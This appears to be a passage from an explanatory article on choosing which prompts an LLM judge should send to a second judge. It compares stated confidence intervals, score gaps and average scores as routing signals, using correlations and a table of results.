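Landesberg asked the judge for a 95% interval around each score, such as "85, between 70 and 95". The width of the interval had a correlation of 0.26 with the benefit of a second opinion, and the spread of five repeated scores predicted the benefit equally well. A small gap between the top two scores might also suggest a close call, but on 500 prompts the gap's correlation with the benefit was only 0.01.

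| How the system chose 25% of prompts | Average quality | Share of the possible improvement over random |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest gap between the top two scores | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest stated intervals | 0.808 | 26% |
| Largest actual benefit, known only in hindsight | 0.836 | 100% |

The expected benefit for prompts with a given signal is a product:

expected benefit = chance that the first judge is wrong × average loss when it is wrong

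A signal can predict how often the judge is wrong without predicting how much correcting it would help. Suppose the judge is wrong on 60% of prompts with a small gap, losing 0.10 each time, and on 30% of prompts with a large gap, losing 0.20 each time. The expected benefit of correcting it is 0.06 per prompt in both cases. Landesberg found a weak pattern of this kind in the full data, where larger gaps went with slightly fewer errors but slightly larger losses.

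Another, simpler explanation for the gap's failure is that the judge almost always tied its top two scores, so the gap was usually zero and could hardly distinguish one prompt from another. Landesberg's data can't rule out that a judge with finer scores would give a more useful gap.

Wider stated intervals went with slightly more errors by the judge (a correlation of 0.08) and with larger losses when it was wrong (0.34). The 20% of prompts with the widest intervals had 3.6 times the expected benefit of the 20% with the narrowest. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference label only 74% of the time, but the system needs only their order by width. The signal was weaker elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.13 on mathematics problems and 0.10 in another test on 300 prompts.

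Asking for intervals roughly doubles the judge's output, and repeated scoring multiplies the number of calls. An alternative without any extra judge output or calls is to combine the gap with the candidates' average score, since prompts with low averages tended to benefit more. On the full 5,000 prompts, this captured 18% of the possible improvement at the same 25% budget.

The table also overstates the benefit of routing, because it assumes a perfect second judge and no real judge is perfect. If the first judge recovers 21% of the possible gain and the second recovers 69%, as GPT-5.2 did, sending a random prompt to the second judge gives about 61% of the benefit that a perfect judge would. Even with a perfect second judge, choosing prompts by interval width added one point of quality on a 100-point scale, so for cheap, low-stakes answers a team may do as well by sending a random share of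 prompts to the second judge.
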